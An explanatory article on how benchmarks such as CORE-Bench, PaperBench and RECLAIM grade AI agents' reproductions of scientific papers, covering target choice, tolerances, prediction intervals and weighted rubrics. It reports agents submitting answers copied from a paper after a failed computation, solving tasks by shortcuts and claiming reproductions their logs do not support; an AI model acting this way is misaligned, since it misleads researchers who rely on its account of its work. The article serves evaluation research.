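# Grading AI reproductions of published scientific results

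## What it means to grade an AI agent's reproduction

Reproducing a published scientific result means obtaining it again from the paper and whatever data and code are available. Because much of modern science is computational, this often involves installing old software, finding the right dataset, running or rewriting the analysis, and comparing the resulting figure with the published one. Since 2024, several research groups have given this job to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing files, running programs and reading the output. The groups test the agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring method. Each task has a target result, which is the specific published quantity, with its conditions, that the agent must recover. A person or program then decides whether the agent recovered it.

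Comparing an agent's number with the published one is not enough to grade a reproduction. The agent can submit the right number without computing anything, or compute carefully and miss the published value because it used a different random seed.

### Reproduction and replication

Scientists have never agreed on what to call an attempt to redo a published result. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each collect their own data. An analyst who reruns an economist's script on the original spreadsheet is attempting a reproduction, while one who runs a new survey to see whether the finding holds is attempting a replication.

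Other communities use the words differently. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) catalogued usage across many fields. Some fields treat the two words as synonyms, while those that distinguish them fall into two groups with opposite definitions. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, published definitions that were the opposite of the National Academies' later ones. The society afterwards swapped them, according to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024).

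The benchmarks also use "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses "reproduction" in the National Academies' sense, and its agents work with the original code and data. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls its task replication, although its agents analyse the original astronomical data. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses both words in a single rule, under which a submission has "replicated" a result only if running it in a fresh setup has "reproduced" that result. Neither of the National Academies' definitions quite fits an agent that has the original data but must write the code from scratch, which is common in these benchmarks. The plain sense of reproduction, obtaining the published result again from the paper and whatever comes with it, covers all of these cases.

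A successful reproduction does not show that the original finding is true, because a faithful reproduction will repeat any mistake in the original analysis. Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had already run successfully, because they wanted to test whether agents could recover the code's output, not to check the numbers printed in the paper.

### One attempt, from paper to verdict

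*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. One of these papers presents SharpZO, a method for tuning models that link images with text. The benchmark's designers chose the target result from this paper before any agent started. It is 79.42% accuracy on the EuroSAT test set of satellite images, after training on sixteen labelled examples per class.

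The agent receives the source text of the paper, its supplement, links to the research artifacts (the data, code, trained model weights and other materials released with it), and a fixed amount of GPU time. It also receives the target result, but not the detailed experimental configuration behind it. The agent installs the software itself, fixes errors, decides how to allocate its computing time and runs the experiment. It then files a structured report on what it ran, what it measured and whether it believes the result reproduced.

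The grader here is an LLM judge, a language model that scores an attempt against a rubric (a list or tree of weighted criteria). It reads the logs, saved outputs and transcript of the run, and is instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified claims. It looks for evidence that every reported number came from an actual run, and compares the agent's experiment with the configuration the designers fixed. If the logs leave doubt, it can recompute the accuracy from the saved outputs, but it does not repeat the experiment. It scores the attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more meets the benchmark's standard for a full reproduction. An attempt that completes only some of the required work can still earn partial credit.

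Other benchmarks set different standards and ask agents for different submissions. In CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench, the agent fills in a form with its answers, and a program compares them with stored values without examining the agent's code. In PaperBench, the agent submits a code repository with a script that should regenerate the results. Before an LLM judge grades anything, the evaluators copy the repository to a new machine and run the script there, a procedure known as a clean rerun. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) applies a similar procedure to simulations in fields such as photonics and chemistry, and accepts only the rerun's output as evidence. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asks for code and data files based on physics papers, and a grading agent compares these files with a reproduction that physicists carried out beforehand.

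| Benchmark | Year | Field | What the agent receives | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, by Siegel and colleagues | 2024 | Computer science, social science, medicine | The authors' code and data, with more or less help in running them | Answers to questions about the code's output |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | 2025 | Machine learning | The paper and the authors' clarifications, without their code | The submitted code, and what it produces in a clean rerun |
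| ReplicationBench, by Ye and colleagues | 2025 | Astrophysics | The paper with the target values removed, the data and written tasks | The submitted numbers |
| PRBench, by Qiu and colleagues | 2026 | Physics | The paper and a task instruction | Understanding of the method, code, accuracy of the data files, completeness |
| RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues | 2026 | Machine learning | The paper, whatever its authors released, and the target result | Logs, outputs and transcript behind the reported number |
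| PaperBenchX, by UniPat AI | 2026 | Electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology, robotics | The paper, a task specification and the scientific software | Evidence that a clean rerun regenerates |

### Match, method and provenance

The right-hand column mixes three separate questions: whether the submitted number matches the target result within the tolerance (the largest difference that still counts as a match), whether the agent followed the method the paper describes, and whether a computation produced the number. Answering the third question requires provenance, a recorded chain from data and code to the submitted number.

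An attempt can pass on one of these and fail on another, as some simple cases show.

| What the agent did | Does the number match? | Did it follow the method? | Did a computation produce the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the authors' code, ran it and reported the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied the published value out of the paper | Yes | No | No |
| Wrote correct code, never ran it, and typed the expected value into the output file | Yes | Yes, in the code | No |
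| Simulated the wrong physical system and happened to land near the published value | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ran the described experiment faithfully and landed outside the tolerance | No | Yes | Yes |

Real runs come close to these cases. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of agents on CORE-Bench to compare what the same model did in different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. One task asked for a classifier's AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes. In one scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 hit a crash, traced it to a file path that was too long, changed one setting and ran the original program to the end. In another, it found the data folder empty because the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the original paper's reported results and submitted an AUC from a different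 experimental condition.

That submission was a fallback answer, which is a guess, a default value or the output of a simplified method that an agent submits when the real computation failed or never ran. CORE-Bench's grader marked it wrong only because the agent had copied the wrong number. If the agent had copied the number from the right line of the results, a grader that compares only numbers would have passed it.

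Checking the method is especially important for simulations. UniPat AI points out that a workflow can run without error and generate plausible numbers while representing the wrong physical system. For example, an antenna model with the wrong boundary conditions still returns a value, and the log correctly records that a computation produced it. Recognizing the error requires knowledge of what the simulation should contain, whether the grader is a person or a model.

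The bottom row of the table is the hardest to judge. When an agent runs a faithful experiment but doesn't match the published result, it may have made a subtle mistake, or the experiment's results may vary that much between seeds and machines. Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation applies to their own results, because no human has reproduced the papers on their hardware.

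Ye and colleagues grade only the number, although they want to measure both faithfulness to the original method and correctness of the result. They do so partly because a program can compare numbers immediately and without subjective judgment. By contrast, Starace and colleagues, who check separately that the code is right, that it ran and that its results match, spent several weeks writing the rubric for each paper. Ye and colleagues also remove the target values from the manuscript before the agent sees it. If an agent has never seen a six-digit count and returns it exactly, it has very probably applied the right filters to the right data, so the match is decent evidence about method and provenance as well. In RECLAIM and PaperBenchX, the published value stays in the paper that the agent reads, so a match by itself proves very little and the grader has to examine how the agent arrived at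 it.

### Three example targets

How close a reproduced number must be to the published one depends on the kind of number. Two ReplicationBench tasks and the SharpZO accuracy show how much targets can differ.

The simplest task is to reproduce a count of 864,268 stars. The agent takes a table from Gaia, a space telescope that maps the Milky Way, and keeps the stars with a well-measured parallax (the small apparent shift that reveals a star's distance), a recorded radial velocity, and a position within 250 parsecs of the Sun in the plane of the galaxy. Ye and colleagues rate this as a few minutes' work for an expert. Filtering a fixed table involves no randomness, so even a 1% tolerance would be far too loose, because a count could be off by more than 8,600 stars and still pass.

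The accuracy of 79.42% comes from training a model, which usually involves randomness. Two faithful runs can differ slightly, so a grader who demanded exact agreement would fail good work. With a tolerance of one percentage point, for example, the acceptance range (the values that count as correct) would be 78.42% to 80.42%.

The remaining target is the median force error of Abacus, a program that simulates gravity among very large numbers of particles. The published value is 1.1e-05, or about one part in 90,000. The agent must rebuild the program's method of calculating forces, apply it to randomly placed particles, compare each force with a high-precision reference calculation, and report the median fractional difference. Ye and colleagues rate this as several weeks' work. With a tolerance of 0.01, the previous example's one percentage point written as a fraction, a solver could pass with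 an error some 900 times larger than the published one.

### Why a wrong grade matters

A grader can err by false acceptance, passing a wrong reproduction, or by false rejection, failing a correct one. CORE-Bench has had flaws that allow both. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, found that some of the benchmark's checks penalised tiny rounding differences and others failed reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. Kapoor's team regraded eight tasks and removed one whose dataset was no longer online. One agent's measured accuracy rose from 78% to 95%, so much of its apparent failure was due to faulty grading. Nadgir and colleagues later identified 20 tasks that an agent could solve through a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it.

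People base decisions on such figures. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out precautions for increasingly capable models. False rejections make a model look less able to do research than it is, so a company that relied on the score could take precautions too late. False acceptances have the opposite effect and also hide how agents go wrong.

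The danger is more immediate for a scientist who uses an agent, because the agent's own account of its work is often all there is to read. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly have agents run experiments, while the researchers judge which results to trust. In RECLAIM's 400 pairings of agent and paper, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the LLM judge credited 73. Agents erred in both directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and was credited with 27. Reading the work more closely may not help someone outside the field. The astrophysicists who reviewed runs for Ye and colleagues found procedural errors that a specialist could identify but others might miss.

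## Choosing the target result and how close is close enough

Before an agent starts, a benchmark's designers choose which of a paper's numbers the agent must reproduce and how close its answers must be. Either choice can change the grade that the same work receives.

### Fixing the target

A machine learning paper may report dozens of numbers for several models and datasets. A grader who chooses a target after seeing the agent's work can pick a number the agent happened to get right, or one it missed. To prevent this, Salunkhe and colleagues recorded five things about each RECLAIM target before any agent ran: the experiment's configuration, the metric, the published value, the scope (the model, dataset or setting the value applies to) and the type of comparison. For example, SharpZO's 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT is a point estimate, so the agent's number must be close to the published one.

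An agent can do everything right and still fail a task if the target result is vague or mistaken. When Nadgir and colleagues went back through CORE-Bench's tasks, they found one that required the best accuracy on a test dataset without specifying which one. Another required the highest value on the vertical axis of a plot, but the stored answer was the lowest.

For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the configuration that needs the least compute while still supporting the central claim. A paper's headline results usually come from its largest model or full set of benchmarks, but a smaller experiment in the same paper can often support the same claim. The SharpZO experiment takes less than 13 minutes on one GPU. The experiments for all 100 papers need about 1,150 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, so a university group can afford to test several agents on them.

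The drawback is that a small experiment may cover only part of what a paper claims. If the claim is that a method keeps its advantage as models grow, a result from the smallest model is weak evidence. Requiring the target to support the central claim should rule out the worst cases, but someone still has to judge what counts as support. In RECLAIM, a language model proposed the targets and the researchers reviewed them. A pass therefore means that one small experiment came out as published, and the paper's main result may still be untested.

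Other benchmarks require more than one number per paper. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues wrote one to eight questions about the output of each paper's code, and an agent passes the task only if it answers all of them correctly. Ye and colleagues had the papers' own authors write most of ReplicationBench's 111 tasks, which cover the main results of 20 papers. An agent that passed every task for a paper would have reproduced much more of it than RECLAIM requires, but writing the tasks takes far more expert time.

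### Types of comparison

Not every claim comes down to a single number. RECLAIM's 100 targets divide as follows.

| Type of target | Number | Example | What the agent must obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 62 | 79.42% accuracy | A value within the tolerance |
| Baseline to beat | 21 | 81.94% accuracy against 79.30% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method | A better result than the baseline |
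| Threshold | 14 | An AUC of at least 0.92, where the paper reports 0.933 | A value past the threshold |
| Size of a difference | 1 | About ten times lower variance | A difference of about that size |
| Range | 1 | An exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0 | A value inside the range |
| Unset | 1 | Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems | No type recorded |

Salunkhe and colleagues' rubric for their LLM judge allows no tolerance when the target is a baseline to beat. If the method scores 41% and the baseline 40%, the claim holds. Without this rule, a grader in the LoRA example could treat 81.94% as a point estimate, allow 5% either way, and accept scores as low as 77.84%. An agent could then pass by reproducing LoRA, the method that the paper claims to beat, which scores 79.30%.

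Strict comparison has problems too. If the method and the baseline are equally good and both results vary at random, the method will beat the baseline about half the time when each is run once. The grade also doesn't depend on the size of the advantage. One of the 21 comparison targets is a hundredfold speed-up, but the rule, read literally, would pass an agent that measured only a twofold speed-up.

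### Absolute and relative tolerance

For point estimates, the grader needs a tolerance. Write T for the target result and x for the number the agent obtained. An absolute tolerance a is in the same units as the result, and the answer passes if

|x − T| ≤ a,

so the acceptance range runs from T − a to T + a. A relative tolerance r is a fraction of the target, and the answer passes if

|x − T| ≤ r × |T|,

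which for a positive target gives a range from T × (1 − r) to T × (1 + r).

In RECLAIM, r is 0.05 unless the paper states its own margin. This default gives very different results when applied to five of the benchmark's point estimates.

| Target | Range under the 5% rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 79.42% accuracy | 75.45% to 83.39% | A baseline up to 3.97 points worse would pass |
| 98.6% success rate | 93.67% to 100% | A run with about 4.5 times the published failure rate would pass |
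| 2.59-fold speed-up | 2.46 to 2.72 | A threefold speed-up would fail |
| Mean squared error of 0.000001259 | 0.000001196 to 0.000001322 | A run with a 10% smaller error would fail |
| Distance of about 0 cm | Exactly 0 cm | Any measurable distance would fail |

A percentage tolerance can be arbitrary because its width depends on how the result is reported. With a 5% tolerance, the lower limit for the 98.6% success rate is 4.93 points below the target. If the same result were reported as a 1.4% failure rate, the tolerance would allow 1.33% to 1.47%, which corresponds to success rates between 98.53% and 98.67%. The lower limit would then be only 0.07 points below the target.

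A relative tolerance also stops working near zero, because 5% of a tiny target leaves almost no margin. Programmers often add a small absolute term to fix this. With its default settings, the function `isclose` in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accepts a value x for a target T when |x − T| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |T|. This margin allows for little more than tiny arithmetic differences.

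### Why faithful runs differ

The tolerance should reflect how much the result varies when someone repeats the work correctly. The smallest differences come from rounding. A printed accuracy of 79.42% can stand for anything from 79.415% to 79.425%, so graders should not require closer agreement than that. Nadgir and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench task in which the code wrote the unrounded accuracy to a text file and showed a rounded value in a figure. The stored answer came from the figure, so an agent that used the text file failed the task.

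Floating-point arithmetic, in which computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, adds a little more variation. The computer rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Most analyses would not be noticeably affected, but a language model can magnify the difference because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each choice depends on the earlier ones. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical change can flip the choice and change the rest of the answer.

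Random seeds, which set the starting point for a program's random numbers, can matter much more. Siegel and colleagues left one program out of CORE-Bench because two runs of the same code gave probabilities of 0.42 and 0.78. Fixing the seed helps only if the agent runs the code in the same order. In another task, the script set its seed at the start and later drew random samples to compute a p-value. An agent that ran only the sampling step got different samples and so a different p-value.

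The spread also differs a lot between papers. One RECLAIM target is an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33 and another is 77.0 ± 1.8. These ranges may not be directly comparable, because authors use ± for the standard deviation between runs, the uncertainty of an average, and other things. Still, a single default percentage is unlikely to suit both targets.

Software versions can change a result even when the code has no randomness. The answer to one CORE-Bench question is a value on a curve that summarises a classifier's performance. Running the code under Python 3.12 with recent libraries gives a different value from the original runs, which used Python 3.6.

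Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured a software effect of this kind in language models. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using five inference engines (programs that run a trained model and return its output) and a reference implementation from the company Hugging Face. The model weights, prompts, numerical precision and GPU stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

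Scores still varied by engine. Pape and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst engine for each of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The median gap is about 3.3 points. The largest is 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.47% with the reference and 61.87% with an engine called Ollama.

Excluding Ollama cuts the gap in that case from 16.6 points to 4.9, so the 16.6 points should not be read as ordinary noise. Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation to default settings that a user can correct, and the rest to small numerical differences from the engines' speed optimisations. Changing the GPU made comparatively little difference, since the largest gap on a second GPU model was 17.2 points.

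An agent often can't tell which engine the authors used. Pape and colleagues searched about 35,000 machine learning papers and found that authors rarely report it. An agent can therefore follow everything in the paper and still miss the published result by several points.

Comparisons between models are more reproducible than single scores, because a change of engine affects both models' scores. Pape and colleagues found that 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the reference did. However, most of the models had reference scores that were far apart, and the one reversal involved two models whose reference scores differed by 2.5 points.

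### Tolerances set by the papers' authors

Ye and colleagues use tolerances submitted by the papers' authors. These should cover the variation between equally correct implementations that comes from random sampling or numerical effects, which is the right kind of variation to allow for when an agent writes its own code. Rerunning the authors' program would not measure it, because every rerun repeats the same programming choices. The authors have also done the analysis themselves, so they will know how much randomness it involves.

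The weakness is that the tolerance depends on one person's judgment. Two astronomers could set different tolerances for the same quantity, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was better. The authors may also be tempted to use their paper's error bars as the tolerance, though these usually measure something else.

In one ReplicationBench task, the agent must locate three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses. The published value for the lowest-mass peak is 9.9 times the mass of the Sun, with a 90% interval from 9.42 to 10.57. That interval reflects how uncertain astronomers are about the real black holes, given the limited number they have observed. The agent works from the same statistical samples that produced the published value, so its answer should match that value far more closely than the interval suggests.

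Requiring every value to match is demanding, as the same task shows. The agent reports nine numbers, a median and the two ends of an interval for each of three peaks, and earns credit only if all nine are within tolerance. If a correct analysis had a 95% chance of landing within tolerance on each number, independently of the others, its chance of getting all nine would be 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%, and the grader would reject more than a third of correct analyses. The nine numbers come from the same samples and tend to be correlated, so the grader would actually reject fewer. A designer who wants 95% of faithful attempts to pass the whole task still needs tolerances wide enough that each number passes more than 95% of the time.

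### A fixed default

RECLAIM's 5% rule is the same for every agent and needs no expert judgment for each paper. The rubric requires the LLM judge to apply the rule even if 5% seems too loose or too tight for a particular claim, though the judge can note the concern for a human to review. Without this requirement, a judge might accept a near miss in one well-written report but not in another.

The 5% rule has no connection to how much a result actually varies. We can test it on one model, Qwen3 30B, using measurements by Pape and colleagues. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the reference score is 45.45%, so the rule would accept 43.18% to 47.72%. That range is too narrow, because four of the five other engines scored between 40.15% and 42.42% and would fail despite using identical model weights. On GSM8K, the reference score is 91.74%, so the rule would accept 87.15% to 96.33%.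 The best and worst engines were only 0.09 points apart on this benchmark, so the allowed margin of 4.59 points in either direction is about 50 times the observed spread.

The RECLAIM target of 94.57 ± 0.33 has the second problem. Five percent of 94.57 is 4.73 points, more than 14 times the published spread.

The number of confirmed reproductions in RECLAIM depends a good deal on the tolerance. The LLM judge confirmed 73 reproductions, and another 76 runs carried out the right experiment but got results outside the tolerance. A slightly wider tolerance would probably have changed the outcome for only a minority of those 76. The judge gave 60 runs a score of 6, which is mainly for results that clearly miss, rather than a 7, which is for results just outside the tolerance.

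### Prediction intervals from repeated runs

Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand to measure how much the results varied. They accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run's result 95% of the time.

The usual formula for such an interval takes a few steps. Suppose that n runs give results with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the results are independent draws from a normal distribution whose true standard deviation is σ. A new run will scatter around the true mean with variance σ². The mean of the earlier runs is also slightly off, with variance σ²/n. The gap between the new run and m combines both errors, so its variance is

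σ² + σ²/n = σ² × (1 + 1/n).

Nobody knows σ, so s takes its place. To allow for the uncertainty in s, the interval uses a multiplier t from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is larger than the familiar 1.96 when n is small. The acceptance range is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For three runs that give 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.82 and s is 0.01. With two degrees of freedom, t is 4.30, and √(1 + 1/3) is 1.155. The half-width is 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05, so the grader would accept anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. This range is much wider than the spread of the three runs because three runs are a poor guide to the result of a fourth. With ten runs and the same s, the half-width would be about 0.024.

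A confidence interval, which estimates the true mean, uses a different formula and would give 0.82 ± 0.025 in this example. A grader who used it would reject too many faithful runs, because the agent submits one new result, not a long-run average.

Even the correct formula is unreliable with three runs, because the value of s depends heavily on chance. If the true standard deviation were one point, 95% of sets of three runs would produce half-widths between about 0.8 and 9.5 points. One paper's range could therefore be more than ten times as wide as another's, even if their results vary equally.

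When all the runs agree, s is zero and the interval is a single point. This is the normal case in CORE-Bench, where only 17 of 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. A single point is fine for a count or the label on a graph, but a correct decimal answer can fail because its last digit differs.

Three runs can also agree by chance. For one question, agents had to identify which line on a plot is highest at a certain step. The designers' three runs gave the same answer, but several agents later failed the question without making any visible mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer changes from run to run. If a program gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three runs will all give that answer about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

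Repeating a program on one setup also doesn't show how much results vary between setups. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve seeds, and Qwen3 30B got exactly 45.45% on GPQA each time with the reference implementation. A prediction interval from those twelve runs would be a single point, and using it would rule out the same four engines as the 5% rule. A useful range has to come from runs that differ in the ways an agent's run may differ, including software versions and hardware. If agents write their own code, at least one run should come from an independent implementation. This takes more work than running the original program three times, but it only has to be done once per target.

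### What a wider range lets in

Widening the range of accepted values reduces false rejections, but it increases false acceptances and makes it easier to pass by guessing.

A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose faithful runs scatter around the published value with a standard deviation of one point, and runs of a weaker baseline scatter equally around a value four points lower. If both distributions are normal, the error rates are as follows.

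| Tolerance | Faithful runs rejected | Baseline runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 5% | 2% |
| 3 points | 0.3% | 16% |
| 4 points | Less than 0.01% | 50% |

A tolerance of two points is reasonable here. Going from three to four points lets almost no additional faithful runs pass but triples the number of baseline runs that pass. The 5% rule gives SharpZO a tolerance of 3.97 points, close to the bottom row, so it would be a bad rule for a result that behaved like this one.

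If the standard deviation were two points instead of one, no tolerance would work well. A tolerance of two points would reject 32% of faithful runs and accept 16% of baseline runs, and a tolerance of four would accept half the baseline runs. The agent would have to average several runs. Averaging four runs would halve the standard deviation and restore the error rates in the table, but it would take four times as much computing.

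The remedy is to check, before any agent starts, which wrong answers fall inside the accepted range. The baseline is an obvious one to check, and it is often in the same table as the target. One RECLAIM target is an accuracy of 65.9%, from a paper that reports 61.4% for its baseline. The 5% rule accepts 62.6% to 69.2%, so the baseline falls outside by 1.2 points. A 7% tolerance would have included it. For the 81.94% result, the 5% range includes LoRA's 79.30%, so Salunkhe and colleagues were right to make that target a comparison.

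Designers can look for common mistakes in the same way. One CORE-Bench task requires an AUC from a drug sensitivity study whose code computes four similar AUCs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the wrong one in two scaffolds, and in a third run it skipped a preprocessing step and got another wrong value. Making these mistakes on purpose would give the designer a list of numbers that the acceptance range must exclude.

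The check only covers mistakes that someone has thought of, so a flawed implementation may still produce a number in the range. If a known wrong answer falls within the range and the designer can't exclude it without also rejecting faithful runs, the number alone isn't enough to grade the run. The designer can then ask for a different quantity, require the agent to run the baseline as well, or have the grader examine the method. None of these checks helps if the published number is wrong, because the range is then centred on the wrong value.

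### How CORE-Bench's scores changed

CORE-Bench is the best-documented case of a benchmark whose accepted ranges were too narrow. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks at its hardest level. Seven had faulty grading because the prediction interval didn't allow for rounding or floating-point differences, or because the stored answer left out a valid alternative. Four were impossible to complete, for example because a dataset had gone offline. Three had faulty questions, and one had the wrong stored answer.

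The new grading script widens the ranges only slightly. It accepts answers within NumPy's default tolerances of either end of the interval, which adds about 0.000008 for an accuracy of 0.82. It also accepts an unrounded result when the stored answer is rounded, and accepts more than one answer for a few questions. Changes this small add almost no risk of accepting wrong answers, so the original ranges had been rejecting correct work for no benefit.

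These repairs, along with the removal of tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut, produced CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in one scaffold, and several other agents solved 38. With so few tasks, the benchmark can no longer separate the best agents by accuracy. The remaining failures are mostly real. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures from nine combinations of model and scaffold, and only two came from precision or rounding. The largest group, 18 failures, involved wrong metrics or computations.

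Princeton University's public leaderboard for the original tasks, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now lists the benchmark as solved. The score of its top entry, Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, rose from 77.78% (35 of 45 tasks) to 95.5% (42 of 44) after regrading. The same model in Claude Code solved 35 of 39 tasks (89.7%) on v1.1.

The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for that top entry. The second-place agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, is still listed at 62.22%, and some of its failures may also be grading errors. Comparing 95.5% with 62.22% therefore mixes two grading standards. Under the same automatic grading, the gap is about 16 points, less than half as large.

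## Partial credit for intermediate steps

Graders use a tolerance to decide whether a final number matches the published one. On hard tasks, most attempts produce no valid number or one that is far off, and a grader who records only success or failure gives them all zero.

### When every agent scores zero

Qiu and colleagues tested six agents on PRBench's 30 physics tasks in early 2026, and none fully reproduced any paper. Success rates of zero show that the tasks were too hard for these agents, but they don't identify the best agent or measure how close any of them came.

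With all-or-nothing scores, graders also need many tasks to distinguish two weak agents. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on each task and another has a 3% chance. On 30 tasks, the chance that both score zero is 0.99³⁰ × 0.97³⁰, or about 30%, so graders could easily miss the threefold difference in success rate.

Some designers award partial credit by adding up weighted criteria, splitting a paper into several tasks, or placing each attempt on an ordered scale. Others write equally detailed criteria but fail any attempt that misses one of them.

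### Weighted rubric trees

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, and wrote a rubric for each paper that the agent never sees. Each rubric is a tree. The top node covers the paper's core contributions, each node below it covers one contribution, and the branches keep dividing until every leaf states a single requirement that an expert who knows the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

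Code Development leaves cover whether the submitted code implements a step correctly, Execution leaves cover whether the clean rerun carried out that step, and Result Match leaves cover whether the outcome agrees with the paper. For example, one of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. One of its Execution leaves requires the rerun to test a simplified version of the prediction method on every listed model and dataset and to record the scores. A Result Match leaf requires the simplified version to score worse in every setup.

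The LLM judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every node also has a weight, which the rubric's writers set by importance, not difficulty, relative to the other nodes under the same parent. The parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

The calculation repeats up the tree, and the score at the top is the attempt's grade.

Suppose a contribution has a code leaf and an execution leaf with weight 1 each, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent that writes and runs the code correctly but gets the wrong result scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4, or 50%, on that contribution. If this contribution has weight 3 and the agent skips the paper's only other contribution, which has weight 1, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4, or 37.5%, on the paper.

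A leaf's share of the grade is the product of the shares along its path to the top. In this example, the result leaf is worth 2/4 of its contribution, and the contribution is worth 3/4 of the paper, so the leaf is worth 37.5% of the grade. Most leaves in a real rubric are worth very little. PaperBench's smallest rubric has 69 leaves and its largest has 1,963, so the average leaf is worth 1.4% of the grade in the smallest and 0.05% in the largest.

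A coarser rubric would take less work to write, but its scores can be misleading. Starace and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same submission at several levels of detail. The model awarded 93% when it graded the whole paper as one item, 48% with nine items, 30% with thirty and 25% with all 361 items in the full rubric.

The scores that Starace and colleagues published in 2025 show where agents of that time earned their credit.

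| Leaf type | Number of leaves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's o1, made to work for the full 12 hours | Best human attempts on three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | 35.4% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result Match | 566 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Overall score | 8,316 | 21.0% | 24.4% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% came from code that looked correct to the judge. Reproducing a paper means matching its results, but Starace and colleagues added other leaf types to their rubrics besides Result Match so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. With Result Match leaves alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would both have scored about zero, although o1 wrote noticeably more of the required code.

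When a rubric grades only code, the grader can't be sure the code is correct without running it. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only code, and o1 scored 43.4% on it. They describe its scores as only weakly correlated with those on the full benchmark (0.48 for o1) and recommend it only as a rough first indication.

### Scores for each stage

*PaperBenchX* applies the same arithmetic to scientific simulations. Its 93 tasks have 3,168 leaves, with a median of 38 per task. Each leaf i gets a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights in a task add up to 1. The task score is

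R = Σ wᵢsᵢ.

The rubric assigns each leaf to a stage of the work. In a task about light reflecting from a layered grating, a modeling leaf checks that the simulated structure has the six specified layers. An execution leaf checks that the clean rerun produced genuine simulator output, and a validation leaf checks that the calculated resonances are stable and agree with each other. Each stage also gets its own score, the weight earned in that stage divided by the weight available. An attempt counts as a full reproduction only if R is above 0.9.

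To see how the stages combine, suppose modeling carries a weight of 0.35, execution 0.30 and validation 0.35. An agent builds a nearly correct model and runs it properly, scoring 0.9 on both stages, but gets the central result wrong and scores 0.2 on validation. Its task score is

R = 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.315 + 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.655.

The agent earns 65.5% for a reproduction whose central result is wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.1% on a PaperBenchX task about an edge coupler, a device that passes light into an optical chip. It received full credit for execution, although one of its optical values was outside the allowed limit.

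The 90% threshold keeps such attempts from counting as full reproductions, but it doesn't guarantee that the central result is right. If the leaf for that result carries less than 10% of the weight, an agent can fail it and still score above 90% by passing everything else. With 38 equally weighted leaves, an agent could fail any three and score 92.1%. Designers who use a threshold should therefore give the central result at least 10% of the weight. Before releasing a task, UniPat AI's experts score some deliberately invalid workflows to check that plausible but wrong results don't earn credit. This should expose the worst of these gaps.

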